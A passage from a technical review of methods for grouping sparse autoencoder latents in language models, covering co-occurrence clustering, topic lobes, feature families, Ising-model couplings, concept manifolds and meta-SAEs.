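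One example of composition is a cluster in Gemma that fires on the word "of" in phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". One latent is active in every case, and the others distinguish the phrases. The latents for "some of" and "all of" fire together on "most of". The "some of" latent is the stronger of the two on "many of", and the "all of" latent is stronger on "almost all of". Together they represent a range of quantities that neither represents alone. A magnitude model that treated their exact strengths as random draws would lose part of this information.

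Grouping latents can also correct the interpretation of a single latent. One cluster in GPT-2 Small has a latent for each day of the week and an eighth that looks like a second latent for Tuesday when examined alone. Examining it with the rest of the cluster showed that it marks day names with no space before them.

But clustering latents by joint firing can miss obvious members of a family. A similar cluster for months lacks May, whose latent is isolated. A cluster for number words in Gemma covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". The latent for "one" rarely fired with the others, even though its decoder direction was the closest of all to a direction for number words that the researchers found with a linear classifier. They suspect that absorption is the cause.

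One cluster in GPT-2 Small contains latents for different uses of the word "how", which can ask a question, describe a manner or express a degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". When the use is clear, mostly the latents for that use activate. In phrases such as "how I train you", which could be a question or part of a statement, the activation is split between latents. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this split may reflect the language model's uncertainty. The model's activation may also lie between two decoder directions for some other reason, so that the SAE needs both to reconstruct it. One could test these explanations by adding earlier words that settle the meaning and checking whether one latent switches off.

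Latents for different readings of a word are opponents, even though counts over a whole corpus put them in the same family. Suppose "how" makes up 1 token in 500. A question latent fires on 50 per cent of these tokens, a degree latent on 40 per cent, and both on 10 per cent. Neither fires on any other word. Among the "how" tokens, the two fire together half as often as chance predicts, and their phi coefficient is −0.41. Over the whole corpus, they fire together 250 times as often as chance predicts, and phi is 0.22. A cluster can therefore contain opponents that show up only in counts for a single word.

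Clarke and colleagues expect composition to fade in wider SAEs. In GPT-2 Small, for example, five latents appeared to track a character's position in short web addresses, and a wider SAE might have a latent for each position. Sparsity also seems to matter, since a similar cluster for "some of" and "all of" separated the phrases more sharply in an SAE on the same Gemma layer with an average of 22 active latents per token instead of about 80. Composition of this kind may therefore come from the SAE rather than the language model. Ambiguity might persist in wider SAEs, because more of a word's readings would have their own latents.

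These examples do not show how common either cause is, because the researchers looked specifically for interpretable cases among Gemma's clusters of five to seven latents. They found Gemma's clusters generally harder to interpret than GPT-2 Small's.

### Shared subject matter

Latents can also fire in the same text because they concern the same subject, even if they respond to different words. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups by counting which latents fired together within blocks of 256 tokens. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B, taking up to four blocks from each, and used an SAE with about 16,000 latents. They then applied spectral clustering, which divides a graph into a chosen number of groups while cutting as little affinity between the groups as possible.

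They call the resulting groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two groups, one was most active in code and mathematics and the other in English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The researchers identified these subjects by checking which lobe had the largest share of its latents active in each type of document. The document types came with the dataset and were not used in the clustering, so this is better evidence than a label written after looking at the groups.

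Li and colleagues also asked whether latents in the same lobe have similar decoder directions. They clustered the latents by direction and compared those clusters with the lobes. They then trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its direction. In both tests, lobes based on phi matched the directions better than lobes based on Jaccard similarity or the three other measures they tried.

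The match was 954 standard deviations above chance in the first test and 74 in the second. These figures rule out coincidence, but they do not measure how closely the groupings agree. The baselines were shuffled labels and random directions, which are easy to beat. The word experiments of Prieto and colleagues suggest that a network can learn similar directions for features because they occur together.

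The window can also be a whole document. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Each embedding represents a whole abstract as one list of numbers, so two latents counted as firing together if both were active for the same abstract.

They looked for what they call feature families, each with a general parent and more specific children. After discarding latents that were hard to describe, they computed

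$$C_{ij}=\frac{\text{number of abstracts with both } i \text{ and } j}{\text{number of abstracts with } i}$$

and dropped values below 0.1. They kept the strongest links that could join the latents without forming a loop, and pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. Each latent with no link pointing to it became the parent of a family. They then removed the parents and repeated the procedure to find smaller families.

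A typical family had five to seven members. One astronomy family included latents for Gaussian processes, transformers and regression analysis. Children often fired with their parent but rarely with one another. The ratio of parent–child to child–child joint firings was between about 7 and 12 in astronomy, depending on the SAE, but 1.2 to 3.5 in computer science. The procedure favours this pattern because it keeps the strongest links and excludes loops. Firing overlap alone can also produce false parent–child pairs.

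When O'Neill and colleagues plotted documents using only the latents in one of these families, many documents lay along straight lines, one for each latent, because they activated only one member. They concluded that the families were not continuous surfaces, unlike the day-of-the-week cluster, where Clarke and colleagues found the days arranged in a ring. O'Neill and colleagues also found no clear groups among the decoder directions. Li and colleagues did find a match between clusters and directions, but they used a different clustering method and a language model's activations instead of text embeddings.

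The families varied in quality. A language model wrote a description of each family, and its predictions from that description scored well for typical families, with F1 between 0.73 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect. But only 23 to 41 per cent of latents belonged to a family that met the researchers' quality threshold, and the researchers judged the low-scoring families mostly spurious. They also tried the families in a search engine for papers. Weakening a whole family in a query changed the results more recognisably than asking a language model to rewrite the query, but strengthening one did not.

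Links due to shared subject matter should be the easiest to identify, because they should weaken when the analyst counts latents as firing together only if they fire on the same token, or counts only within text on a single subject. Links due to composition or ambiguity occur on single tokens and should remain after both changes. The analyst can separate these two by checking whether both meanings apply at once, as they do on "most of", or whether more context would rule one out.

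### From describing latents to auditing data

The early studies mainly described groups of latents, while more recent work also uses the groups in practical tasks and tests them by the results. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used clusters to examine data for post-training, the stage that shapes how a language model responds to users. They clustered latents because a wide SAE can split one behaviour among many latents.

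Their SAE had about 65,000 latents and was trained on a version of Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 24 according to the main text but layer 20 according to the appendix. They recorded whether each latent fired on each sample of the SAE's training data, and kept the 1 per cent of pairs with the highest normalised mutual information. That would be about 21 million links, or about 650 per latent, if every latent were included. They then used the Leiden algorithm, which moves latents between groups to find groups with many strong links within them and few between them. Removing groups of fewer than four latents left 814 clusters.

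The dataset under examination, Dolci, has about 260,000 pairs of responses, each with one marked as preferred. For each pair and cluster, Bhalla and colleagues computed the score

$$u=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\big(c_g-r_g\big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents in the cluster, and $c_g$ is 1 if latent $g$ fires on more than 1 per cent of tokens in the preferred response and 0 otherwise. The number $r_g$ is the equivalent for the rejected response. The researchers also sorted the response pairs by topic and looked for topics in which a cluster's score was unusually high or low.

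This gave a forecast of what the model would learn. After the model was trained on the preferences, the changes in its responses closely matched the forecast, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. The analysis also showed that some examples rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model became less likely to refuse them. This is the strongest practical result for clusters of latents so far. But averaging over many latents reduces noise even if they are unrelated, so a forecast from random groups of the same sizes would show how much the clustering contributed.

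A rule that keeps the top 1 per cent of pairs always leaves links, however weak they are. The number of clusters, 814, therefore does not show how strongly latents depend on one another, and it need not conflict with the finding that wider SAEs have less clustering.

Other recent work groups latents without counting joint firings. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) shows that the SAE objective with an L1 penalty follows from a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of themes. In this model, a document's embedding is the sum of many small contributions, each from one topic. On this view, a latent represents a theme more than a mechanism for steering. The derivation assumes that topic strengths are independent given the document's mixture, so it does not provide a way to group latents.

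They add the grouping afterwards. For each latent $k$, they learn a probability $B_{ki}$ for every word $i$ and average the words' vectors $w_i$:

$$T_k=\sum_i B_{ki}\,w_i.$$

The k-means algorithm then merges latents with similar averages into any chosen number of topics. These topics were more coherent than those of established topic models on text and images, and remained diverse. Two latents can join the same topic even if they never fire together, which helps group narrow latents that each cover part of one theme. But words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, so the method could also merge opponents.

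Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, instead gave each latent a graph of the tokens that occur near its strong activations. They grouped 2,048 latents from GPT-2 Small by the similarity of these graphs, so latents for different content could be grouped together if the patterns around them were alike. They then measured how often latents in the same group responded to the same broad type of token, such as letters or punctuation. Grouping by graphs scored 0.76, compared with 0.75 for decoder directions and 0.85 for simple counts of nearby tokens. The test favours token counts, but it gives little reason to prefer graphs for grouping latents.

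### Why clusters miss opponents

A graph that keeps only strong positive links cannot show which latents are opponents. Two latents that never fire together have a Jaccard similarity of zero, the lowest possible value, but so do two unrelated latents that have not yet fired together, and the cut-off removes both links. A clustering algorithm may put opponents into different groups, but it does the same with unrelated latents.

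Lobes have the same limitation. Many latents on the code and prose sides probably do exclude each other, but the algorithm has to assign every latent to a side, including any that are independent of the distinction.

Phi keeps the sign, but it is very small for rare latents that exclude each other. If two latents with firing rates $p_a$ and $p_b$ never fire together,

$$\phi=-\sqrt{\frac{p_a\,p_b}{(1-p_a)(1-p_b)}}.$$

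Two latents that each fire at a rate of 1 in 1,000 have a phi of about −0.001 if they never fire together and 1 if they always do. Ranking pairs by the absolute value of phi would still put nearly all the families first.

Mutual information has a different problem, because it is high both for latents that tend to fire together and for latents that tend to exclude each other. The table compares the linked pair from the start of the section with two exclusive pairs, again in 10,000 windows.

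| Pair | A fires | B fires | Both fire | Phi | Jaccard | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 200 | 100 | 50 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Exclusive, rare | 200 | 100 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Exclusive, frequent | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.43 |

The frequent exclusive pair scores more than twice as high as the linked pair, because when one latent fires, the other never does. A graph built from mutual information would join these opponents with a strong link, and a clustering algorithm could place them in the same family. This is most likely when the windows are long texts, because latents then fire in a larger share of the windows.

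Such a mixture could hide differences between responses in the audit of preference data. Suppose a cluster had five latents for refusing a request and five for complying with it. If the preferred response refused and the rejected one complied, the first five latents would each add 1 to the sum and the other five would each add −1. The score would be zero, even though the responses differ on all ten latents.

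Recording the sign of phi next to each mutual information score would prevent this and take almost no extra computation, since both come from the same four counts. The sign would still be based on the two latents alone, so it could reflect a third latent or a difference between subjects. The couplings of an Ising model can account for these effects if the model includes the right latents.

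## Positive and negative couplings between latents

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, fitted an Ising model to the firing patterns of many latents at once, as Garrigues and Olshausen had done for image features. They were looking for groups of latents that jointly represent one continuous concept, such as temperature or the day of the week, and they expected the latents in some of these groups to exclude one another.

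### Direct and indirect links

The model has the same form as the one for image features. Each latent has a state $s_i$, which is 1 when the latent fires and −1 when it does not. A field $h_i$, the counterpart of the bias in the image model, accounts for the latent's firing rate, so a latent that fires almost everywhere gets a large field but need not have strong couplings. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is zero exactly when latents $i$ and $j$ are independent given the states of all the others.

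In a hypothetical example, one latent fires in sentences from weather reports, a second in sentences that contain a number, and a third in sentences that name a place.

| Weather latent | Sentences | Number fires | Place fires | Both fire | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Silent | 9,000 | 900 | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| All sentences | 10,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 340 | 196 |

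Over all sentences, the number and place latents fire together 1.7 times as often as chance predicts, and their phi coefficient is 0.12. Their coupling is

$$J=\frac14\ln\frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}},$$

where the counts come only from sentences in which the weather latent has the same state. Both rows give zero, because weather reports account for the whole correlation. The weather latent has a coupling of about 0.55 with each of the others. If the analyst left it out of the model, the number and place latents would get a coupling of 0.21.

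Adding a third latent can also reverse the sign of the coupling between two others. In the earlier example of the word "how", the question latent and the degree latent were positively correlated over the corpus but tended not to fire together on the word itself. An Ising model of these two latents alone gives a coupling of about 1.5. Adding a latent that fires on every "how" changes it to about −0.45, so couplings can reveal opponents that a cluster would hide.

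Biologists use couplings in a similar way. *Improved contact prediction in proteins* (2012) uses them to distinguish positions in a protein that interact directly from positions that are correlated through others. The method works only if the data include the common cause. *Inverse statistical problems* (Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg, 2017) discusses this problem for recordings from the retina, where the correlations may come from unrecorded cells. Similarly, an SAE may have no latent for the shared context, or absorption may have kept that latent from firing on some of the relevant text.

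The model also includes only pairwise interactions. Among all distributions with the observed firing rates and pair frequencies, it has the least additional structure. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, built models on this principle for up to 120 neurons. Nguyen and colleagues report that pairwise models describe neurons well when far fewer than one neuron is active in a typical time window, and that the models' limits become apparent at around 100 neurons. An SAE with 64 active latents per token is far outside that low-activity range, so combinations of three or more latents could matter.

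### Fitting the model

The Ising formula gives only relative probabilities. Converting them to actual probabilities requires a sum over every possible firing pattern, and 512 latents have about $10^{154}$ of them. Bhalla and colleagues avoided the sum by using pseudo-likelihood, which predicts each latent from all the others:

$$P(s_i=1\mid\text{others})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-2(h_i+\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}s_j)\big)}.$$

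This is a logistic regression. *Biases in Inverse Ising Estimates of Near-Critical Behaviour* (2023) explains that the regressions can run separately, which makes the method easy to parallelise. Separate regressions give two estimates of each coupling, one from predicting $i$ and one from predicting $j$. Bhalla and colleagues kept the couplings symmetric by averaging the two estimates throughout the optimisation.

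They followed IsingFit, a procedure from psychology that uses a penalty to set weak couplings to zero. They chose the strength of the penalty with a criterion that balances fit against the number of remaining couplings. They then grouped the latents with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with strong internal links. They used the absolute values of the couplings, so two latents that exclude each other can be linked as strongly as two that fire together. Finally, they tested whether the activity of each group varied mainly along a few directions.

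They describe this fit for 512 latents, which form about 131,000 pairs. Their main SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 latents and therefore about 537 million pairs, but they do not explain how they adapted the procedure to that size.

Shortlisting the pairs first can reduce the work. *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs*, a blog post, describes this for an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 27B. The author kept each latent's most strongly correlated partners, used penalised linear regression on the firing strengths to discard indirect links, and repeated this on 30 samples of text and on shuffled data. About 57,000 links appeared in at least two samples, against about 2,000 expected by chance, but only 302 appeared in all 30. The most stable groups were mostly grammatical, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "to be". The strength of a link was only weakly related to the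 similarity of the decoder directions.

Shortlisting pairs by correlation is a poor way to find opponents, because rare latents that exclude each other have a phi close to zero and would seldom be shortlisted. The "how" latents might be shortlisted because their overall correlation is positive, but the obligation and person latents from the contracts example would not be, because theirs is zero.

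A TopK encoder causes a different problem because exactly $k$ latents fire on each token, so the other latents determine whether any given latent fires. It fires if $k-1$ of the others do and is silent if $k$ of them do. Without a penalty, a regression could therefore predict every latent perfectly by making all its couplings equal and strongly negative.

Boot, de Ron and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score*, studied a milder version of this problem, which arises when psychologists include only people with at least a certain number of symptoms. This selection weakens positive couplings and can turn weak or absent ones negative. Their correction removes the cases in which the other symptoms determine the last one, but with TopK that would remove every token. A penalty on couplings should limit the bias, because it discourages fitting hundreds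 of negative ones. The problem is also smaller for the Llama SAE that Bhalla and colleagues used to search for groups, since it fixed the number of active latents per batch of tokens rather than per token.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Llama's activations for days of the week lie roughly on a circle, which fits in two dimensions, and those for years lie roughly on a helix, which fits in three. Bhalla and colleagues call such shapes manifolds. How an SAE divides a manifold among its latents should affect the signs of the couplings.

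| Regime | Latents in the group | Firing pattern | Couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as the shape's dimensions | The same latents fire everywhere on the shape | Positive |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few latents fire in each region | Strongly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | Overlapping sets of latents fire in each region | Mixed |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, showed why an SAE might tile. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and found that extra latents slightly reduced the total loss. The gain is small because of the geometry. With $n$ evenly spaced decoder directions, a point on a unit circle halfway between two neighbours needs a total strength of $1/\cos(\pi/n)$, which is 1.41 for 4 latents,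 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24.

Capture is harder for an SAE than the table suggests, because latents cannot be negative. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) points out that a ReLU restricts a group of directions to a cone. For example, two latents at right angles reach only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin. Three evenly spaced latents can reach the whole circle, with at most two needed for each point. If the circle contributes to 1 activation in 12, any two of these three latents fire together nine times as often as expected by chance over the whole data set, but a quarter less often than expected by chance among the activations the circle contributes to.

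To assign a group $G$ to a regime, Bhalla and colleagues compare its size with the shape's dimension and average the signs of its couplings:

$$\rho(G)=\frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\operatorname{sign}(J_{ab}).$$

A $\rho$ near 1 indicates capture if the group is small, and a $\rho$ near −1 indicates shattering if the group is large. Large groups with values in between are diluted. In the circle with eight latents, each point needs only the two nearest latents. If the couplings follow the firing pattern, the 8 pairs of neighbours have positive couplings and the other 20 pairs have negative ones, so $\rho\approx-0.43$. This group would count as shattered with a threshold of 0.4 and as diluted with a threshold of 0.5.

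The average does not account for the strength of the couplings, and every coupling that the penalty sets to zero moves it closer to zero. A group of rare latents could therefore look diluted simply because there was too little text to establish that its members exclude each other.

### A test with known shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and line segments. They placed each of the 48 shapes in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them all to the same typical size. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus very slight noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on this data, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once.

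Capture measures how much of a shape's variation is reconstructed by the few latents whose decoder directions best account for it. It was highest with about four active latents, but the couplings gave the clearest groups with between about 8 and 16. That range is closer to the number needed to represent the shapes, since four of them together have 10.5 dimensions on average. In a real model, where nobody knows the right groups, the setting that gives the most compact latents may not be the one that makes families easiest to find.

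Reconstructing the data from the recovered groups reproduced the topology and geometry of all eight kinds of shape, even outside the capture regime. The evidence for groups held together by exclusion was weaker. With the fewest active latents, where exclusion should have been strongest, different shapes shared latents and the groups were indistinct. With many active latents, the groups fragmented.

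The test was easy in two respects. The 48 shapes need only 126 dimensions in total, so the space could have held them all without overlap, although their random placement did cause some. Each data point also contained four shapes chosen uniformly at random, so no two shapes tended to occur together. The data set therefore could not test one reason Bhalla and colleagues chose the Ising model, which was to separate latents for one concept from latents for different concepts that often occur together. The Ising model removes indirect links, but two concepts can have a direct link without belonging to the same shape.

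Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested this harder case with 128 artificial features, half straight and half curved. They grouped SAE latents by partial correlation, a linear counterpart of the coupling, and measured how well the best group reconstructed each feature. The average $R^2$ was 0.65 when features occurred independently and 0.59 when some tended to occur together. With a second grouping method, it fell from 0.60 to 0.41. Single latents scored 0.36 in both cases, so grouping still helped. They had also tried Ising couplings on SAEs for vision models, "but without great success".

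### Concepts in Llama

For Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues collected activations for nine concepts, including age, colour, temperature and formality. Most came from simple templates, such as a sentence giving the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. Moving an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly. This is evidence that the shapes affect the model's behaviour and are not just a product of the plotting method.

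The researchers trained SAEs of five types on layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. When they repeated the capture test, accuracy kept improving well after the number of latents had passed the dimension of the shape, so they concluded that the SAEs were in the dilution regime. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years with the same last digit, while others covered a decade.

SAEs of different types had rather different decoder directions, but their latents gave similar coordinates on a given shape. A family may therefore be more stable across SAE types than its individual latents, which is a reason to want a second layer.

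Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of affinity between latents: similarity of decoder directions, correlation of firing strengths, pointwise mutual information, the share of one latent's firings in which another also fires, and Ising couplings. They took the three latents that best accounted for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and plotted the affinities between them. The share of joint firings and the Ising couplings separated the concepts most clearly, while decoder directions and correlations of firing strength did not separate them clearly.

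The comparison is small, because nine latents form only 36 pairs and only 9 of those are within a concept. The researchers also chose the latents using labelled examples, which an unsupervised search could not do. The result gives little reason to prefer the Ising model, because a simple count of joint firings did about as well. That count can be high only for latents that fire together, so its success suggests that the latents in these families were linked at least partly by joint firing.

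The full procedure, applied to an SAE with an average of 64 active latents per token, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which tracks uncertainty in scientific text, such as the degree of measurement error. This discovery is promising, but a few selected groups are not enough to tell how often the procedure finds a coherent concept.

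Bhalla and colleagues call recovery after training "possible but unreliable". Many latents respond to several parts of a concept or to more than one concept, which blurs the links between them. Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama, and they expect the couplings to form the least distinct groups in that regime.

### Exclusion within a family

A negative coupling can link members of the same family, unlike the opposite weights on clicks and harmonics in the sound model. If an SAE splits the days of the week into separate latents, the ones for Monday and Tuesday will exclude each other because they are alternatives within one concept.

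Members of a family can also have opposite meanings. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's summary of its own research, one temperature latent has a label about cold weather and another has a label about extreme heat, and they fire at opposite ends of the same range. A negative coupling would not distinguish this pair, who are opponents in the everyday sense, from Monday and Tuesday, which are not.

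Exclusion does not always imply a shared concept, either. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) notes that negative correlations are common in language and gives the example of Harry Potter and French poetry, which are unrelated. Grouping by the absolute values of couplings could put such topics in one family if their exclusion was strong enough. The signs would not then distinguish unrelated topics from weekdays, because they would be negative in both cases.

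The rest of the coupling matrix might help distinguish related latents that exclude each other from unrelated ones that do. Latents for Monday and Tuesday should have similar couplings to other latents, for example positive ones to latents for dates, meetings and opening hours. Latents for Harry Potter and French poetry should share fewer of these partners. An analyst could therefore look for pairs that exclude each other but have similar couplings to the rest of the dictionary. Opposing temperature latents would be harder to find this way, because cold and heat also occur in different contexts, such as snow and drought.

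It is not yet clear how many families in real SAEs depend on exclusion between their latents. Clarke and colleagues found the weekday latents of GPT-2 Small by looking for latents that fire together, so at least some of them were active on the same tokens in that SAE. Where exclusion dominates, a coupling matrix can record all 21 exclusive pairs among seven weekdays. A signed second-layer unit contrasts only two sets of latents at a time, so a magnitude model would need several units for the same family.

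## SAEs trained on decoder directions

A meta-SAE is trained on the decoder directions of the first SAE to find components that many of those directions share. Unlike clustering and coupling methods, it doesn't need a record of which latents fire on which text. It therefore groups latents into families by direction, and the members of a family may or may not fire together.

### From directions to meta-latents

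A meta-SAE works like an ordinary SAE, with decoder directions in place of activations. Its encoder converts a direction $d_i$ into a short list of strengths, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the direction:

$$\hat d_i=\sum_k m_{ik}\,u_k+b,\qquad m_{ik}\ge 0.$$

Each $u_k$ is the direction of a meta-latent, a unit of the second dictionary. The strength $m_{ik}$ is how much meta-latent $k$ contributes to latent $i$, and $b$ is an offset. Training minimises the squared difference between $d_i$ and $\hat d_i$ while keeping most strengths at zero. The second dictionary has to be much smaller than the first, or it could copy every direction.

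Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about 4 of them active for each latent, so the average meta-latent was active for about 85 latents. Because 49,152 examples are few for training an SAE, they went through the set 2,000 times. The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would account for roughly 5 per cent of another random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. Training the dictionary would raise that figure, but probably to far less than 55 per cent.

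Leask and two of his co-authors had introduced the method in a 2024 blog post. They list six meta-latents for the Einstein latent, with strengths of 0.31 for science, 0.30 for prominent figures, 0.25 for astronomy, 0.21 for German names and places, 0.20 for electricity and 0.19 for words starting with a capital E. If these six directions had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, they would account for about 37 per cent of the Einstein direction's squared length. The rest may be specific to Einstein or may consist of components that the small dictionary lacks.

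The latents most similar to the Einstein latent in the same SAE differ from its meta-latents. These neighbours include one for physics, at a cosine similarity of 0.50, and one for Edison, at 0.47. Edison resembles Einstein but is not one of his properties, whereas the meta-latents mostly represent properties. Each latent can belong to several meta-latent families at once.

To test the decompositions, Leask and colleagues had a language model describe each meta-latent. They then showed it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong candidates were random latents, and it would be harder to tell apart related latents, such as those for Einstein and Edison. Some meta-latents have no clear meaning.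 Bart and colleagues could not interpret the most frequent one, which was active for 2 per cent of latents, or nearly a thousand.

This training weights every latent equally, however rarely it fires. That is an advantage over counting how often latents fire together, because the counts for two very rare latents are too small to be useful, while their directions are as easy to compare as any others. Equal weighting also changes what the second dictionary learns. A commenter on the blog post expected meta-latents to be coarser than ordinary latents for concepts that are frequent in text, and finer for rare ones.

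### Why latents share components

Leask and colleagues came to meta-SAEs through SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding a latent usually improved the reconstruction if the smaller SAE had nothing similar. If the smaller SAE already had a similar latent, adding the new one made the reconstruction worse, so the new latent had to replace the old one. Some replacements resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents and seemed to combine them.

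Training favours such combinations for the same reason that it favours absorption. If the language model represents the three colours and three shapes from the earlier example as six orthogonal unit vectors, encoding a blue square with a single latent uses one active latent instead of two and gives a smaller L1 penalty. Both the L1 penalty and a limit on the number of active latents therefore favour latents for the nine colour-shape combinations, even if colour and shape are independent in the data.

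Each of the nine directions still combines two of the original six. The direction for blue squares is 0.71 times blue plus 0.71 times square, so its cosine similarity is 0.5 with the direction for blue circles and 0 with the direction for red circles. A meta-SAE with six meta-latents, two of them active per latent, can rebuild all nine directions exactly. It puts the three blue latents in one family and the three square latents in another.

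Here the decoder directions contain information about these families that firing counts on single tokens lack. If each token describes one shape and all combinations are equally common, every pair of the nine latents has a phi coefficient of −0.125, whether or not the two share a colour.

Latents can also share components because one feature implies another. Bart and colleagues argue that Einstein always implies science and Germany, so the code is sparsest when the Einstein latent also adds those directions. Latents can share components after a split, too. When they trained one meta-SAE on eight SAEs of different sizes, a latent for "talk" in the SAE with 24,576 latents had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, the "talk" latent split into seven. The six they list all kept this meta-latent, and five added others, such as one for verbs used as nouns. The meta-SAE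 thus regrouped the pieces of a split latent, although training on several sizes may have helped by repeating the broader directions.

Decoder directions sometimes share a component because the SAE learned them incorrectly. In toy models, *Sparse but Wrong* found that an SAE with too many or too few active latents learns decoder directions that mix parts of correlated and anti-correlated features, which makes otherwise unrelated latents more similar. A meta-SAE could group these latents into a family, so it would be worth checking that a family appears at more than one sparsity setting.

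### Comparison with smaller SAEs

If the latents of a large SAE combine those of a smaller one, meta-latents should resemble the smaller SAE's latents. Bart and colleagues found that many meta-latents had a close match (cosine above 0.7) in an SAE with 3,072 latents but not in the one with 49,152. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the most similar ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

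The groupings agree less well. Bart and colleagues linked two latents of the large SAE if they shared a meta-latent. They then built a second graph that linked two latents if both were similar to the same latent of the smaller SAE. They set the similarity cut-off so that both graphs had the same number of links. Only 29 per cent of the links were the same. This is well above chance, since fewer than 1 per cent of all pairs would be linked if every meta-latent had 85 members, but most of the links still depend on the method. A cut-off applies to each similarity separately, whereas a sparse code allows only about four meta-latents per latent, so a strong component can displace a weaker one.

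An informal experiment suggests that the language model uses some of the shared components. Bart and colleagues removed three meta-latents from the Tokyo latent's direction and added one for Romance-language features from the Paris latent. GPT-2 Small then favoured French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency. It still placed Tokyo in Japan, but Japan's lead over France in log-probability fell from 5.8 to 1.0. They found this edit by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents. Another edit used a meta-latent for the ending "-us" and made the model place Tokyo in France, so the effects of meta-latents do not always match their labels.

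### Training both layers together

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used meta-SAEs to compare SAEs by how much their latents have in common. In their Matryoshka design, the first latents in the dictionary must reconstruct the activations without the rest, which discourages latents that combine features. For SAEs with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the ordinary SAE's decoder directions and 42 per cent in the Matryoshka SAE's. The 55 per cent is not comparable with the figure from Leask and colleagues, because this meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as the SAE, instead of about a twentieth. For ordinary SAEs, the explained share grew with dictionary size, as the argument about coloured shapes predicts.

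Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, made the measure part of the training. The first SAE's objective gains a penalty for directions that the meta-SAE can rebuild:

$$\frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i-\hat d_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

If $\sigma^2=1$ and the directions have length 1, a latent contributes 1 to the sum when its direction is reconstructed perfectly, 0.64 when 45 per cent of the direction's squared length is missing from the reconstruction, and 0.37 when all of it is missing. Training alternates between ten steps on the first SAE, with the meta-SAE held constant, and five steps on the meta-SAE. The first SAE's steps move its directions away from their reconstructions, and the meta-SAE's steps then fit it to the new directions.

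Levinson trained an SAE with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents on GPT-2 Large. The description score in the table measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to tell real examples from altered ones, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute phi between latents | 0.00227 | 0.00210 |
| Description score | 0.230 | 0.248 |
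| Reconstruction error | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| Increase in the language model's loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Phi fell by 7.5 per cent and the description score rose by 7.6 per cent, though only 51.6 per cent of matched latents improved. The fall in phi may be overstated. It comes from the best of nine settings, and it would be about 2 per cent if measured against the average phi of four other ordinary SAEs, which was about 0.00215. Levinson does not explain why the main baseline was higher. With the strongest penalty, phi rose by about 3 per cent and the reconstruction error by 13 to 20 per cent. Levinson suggests that this penalty pushed directions apart even where their similarity reflected real structure in the data.

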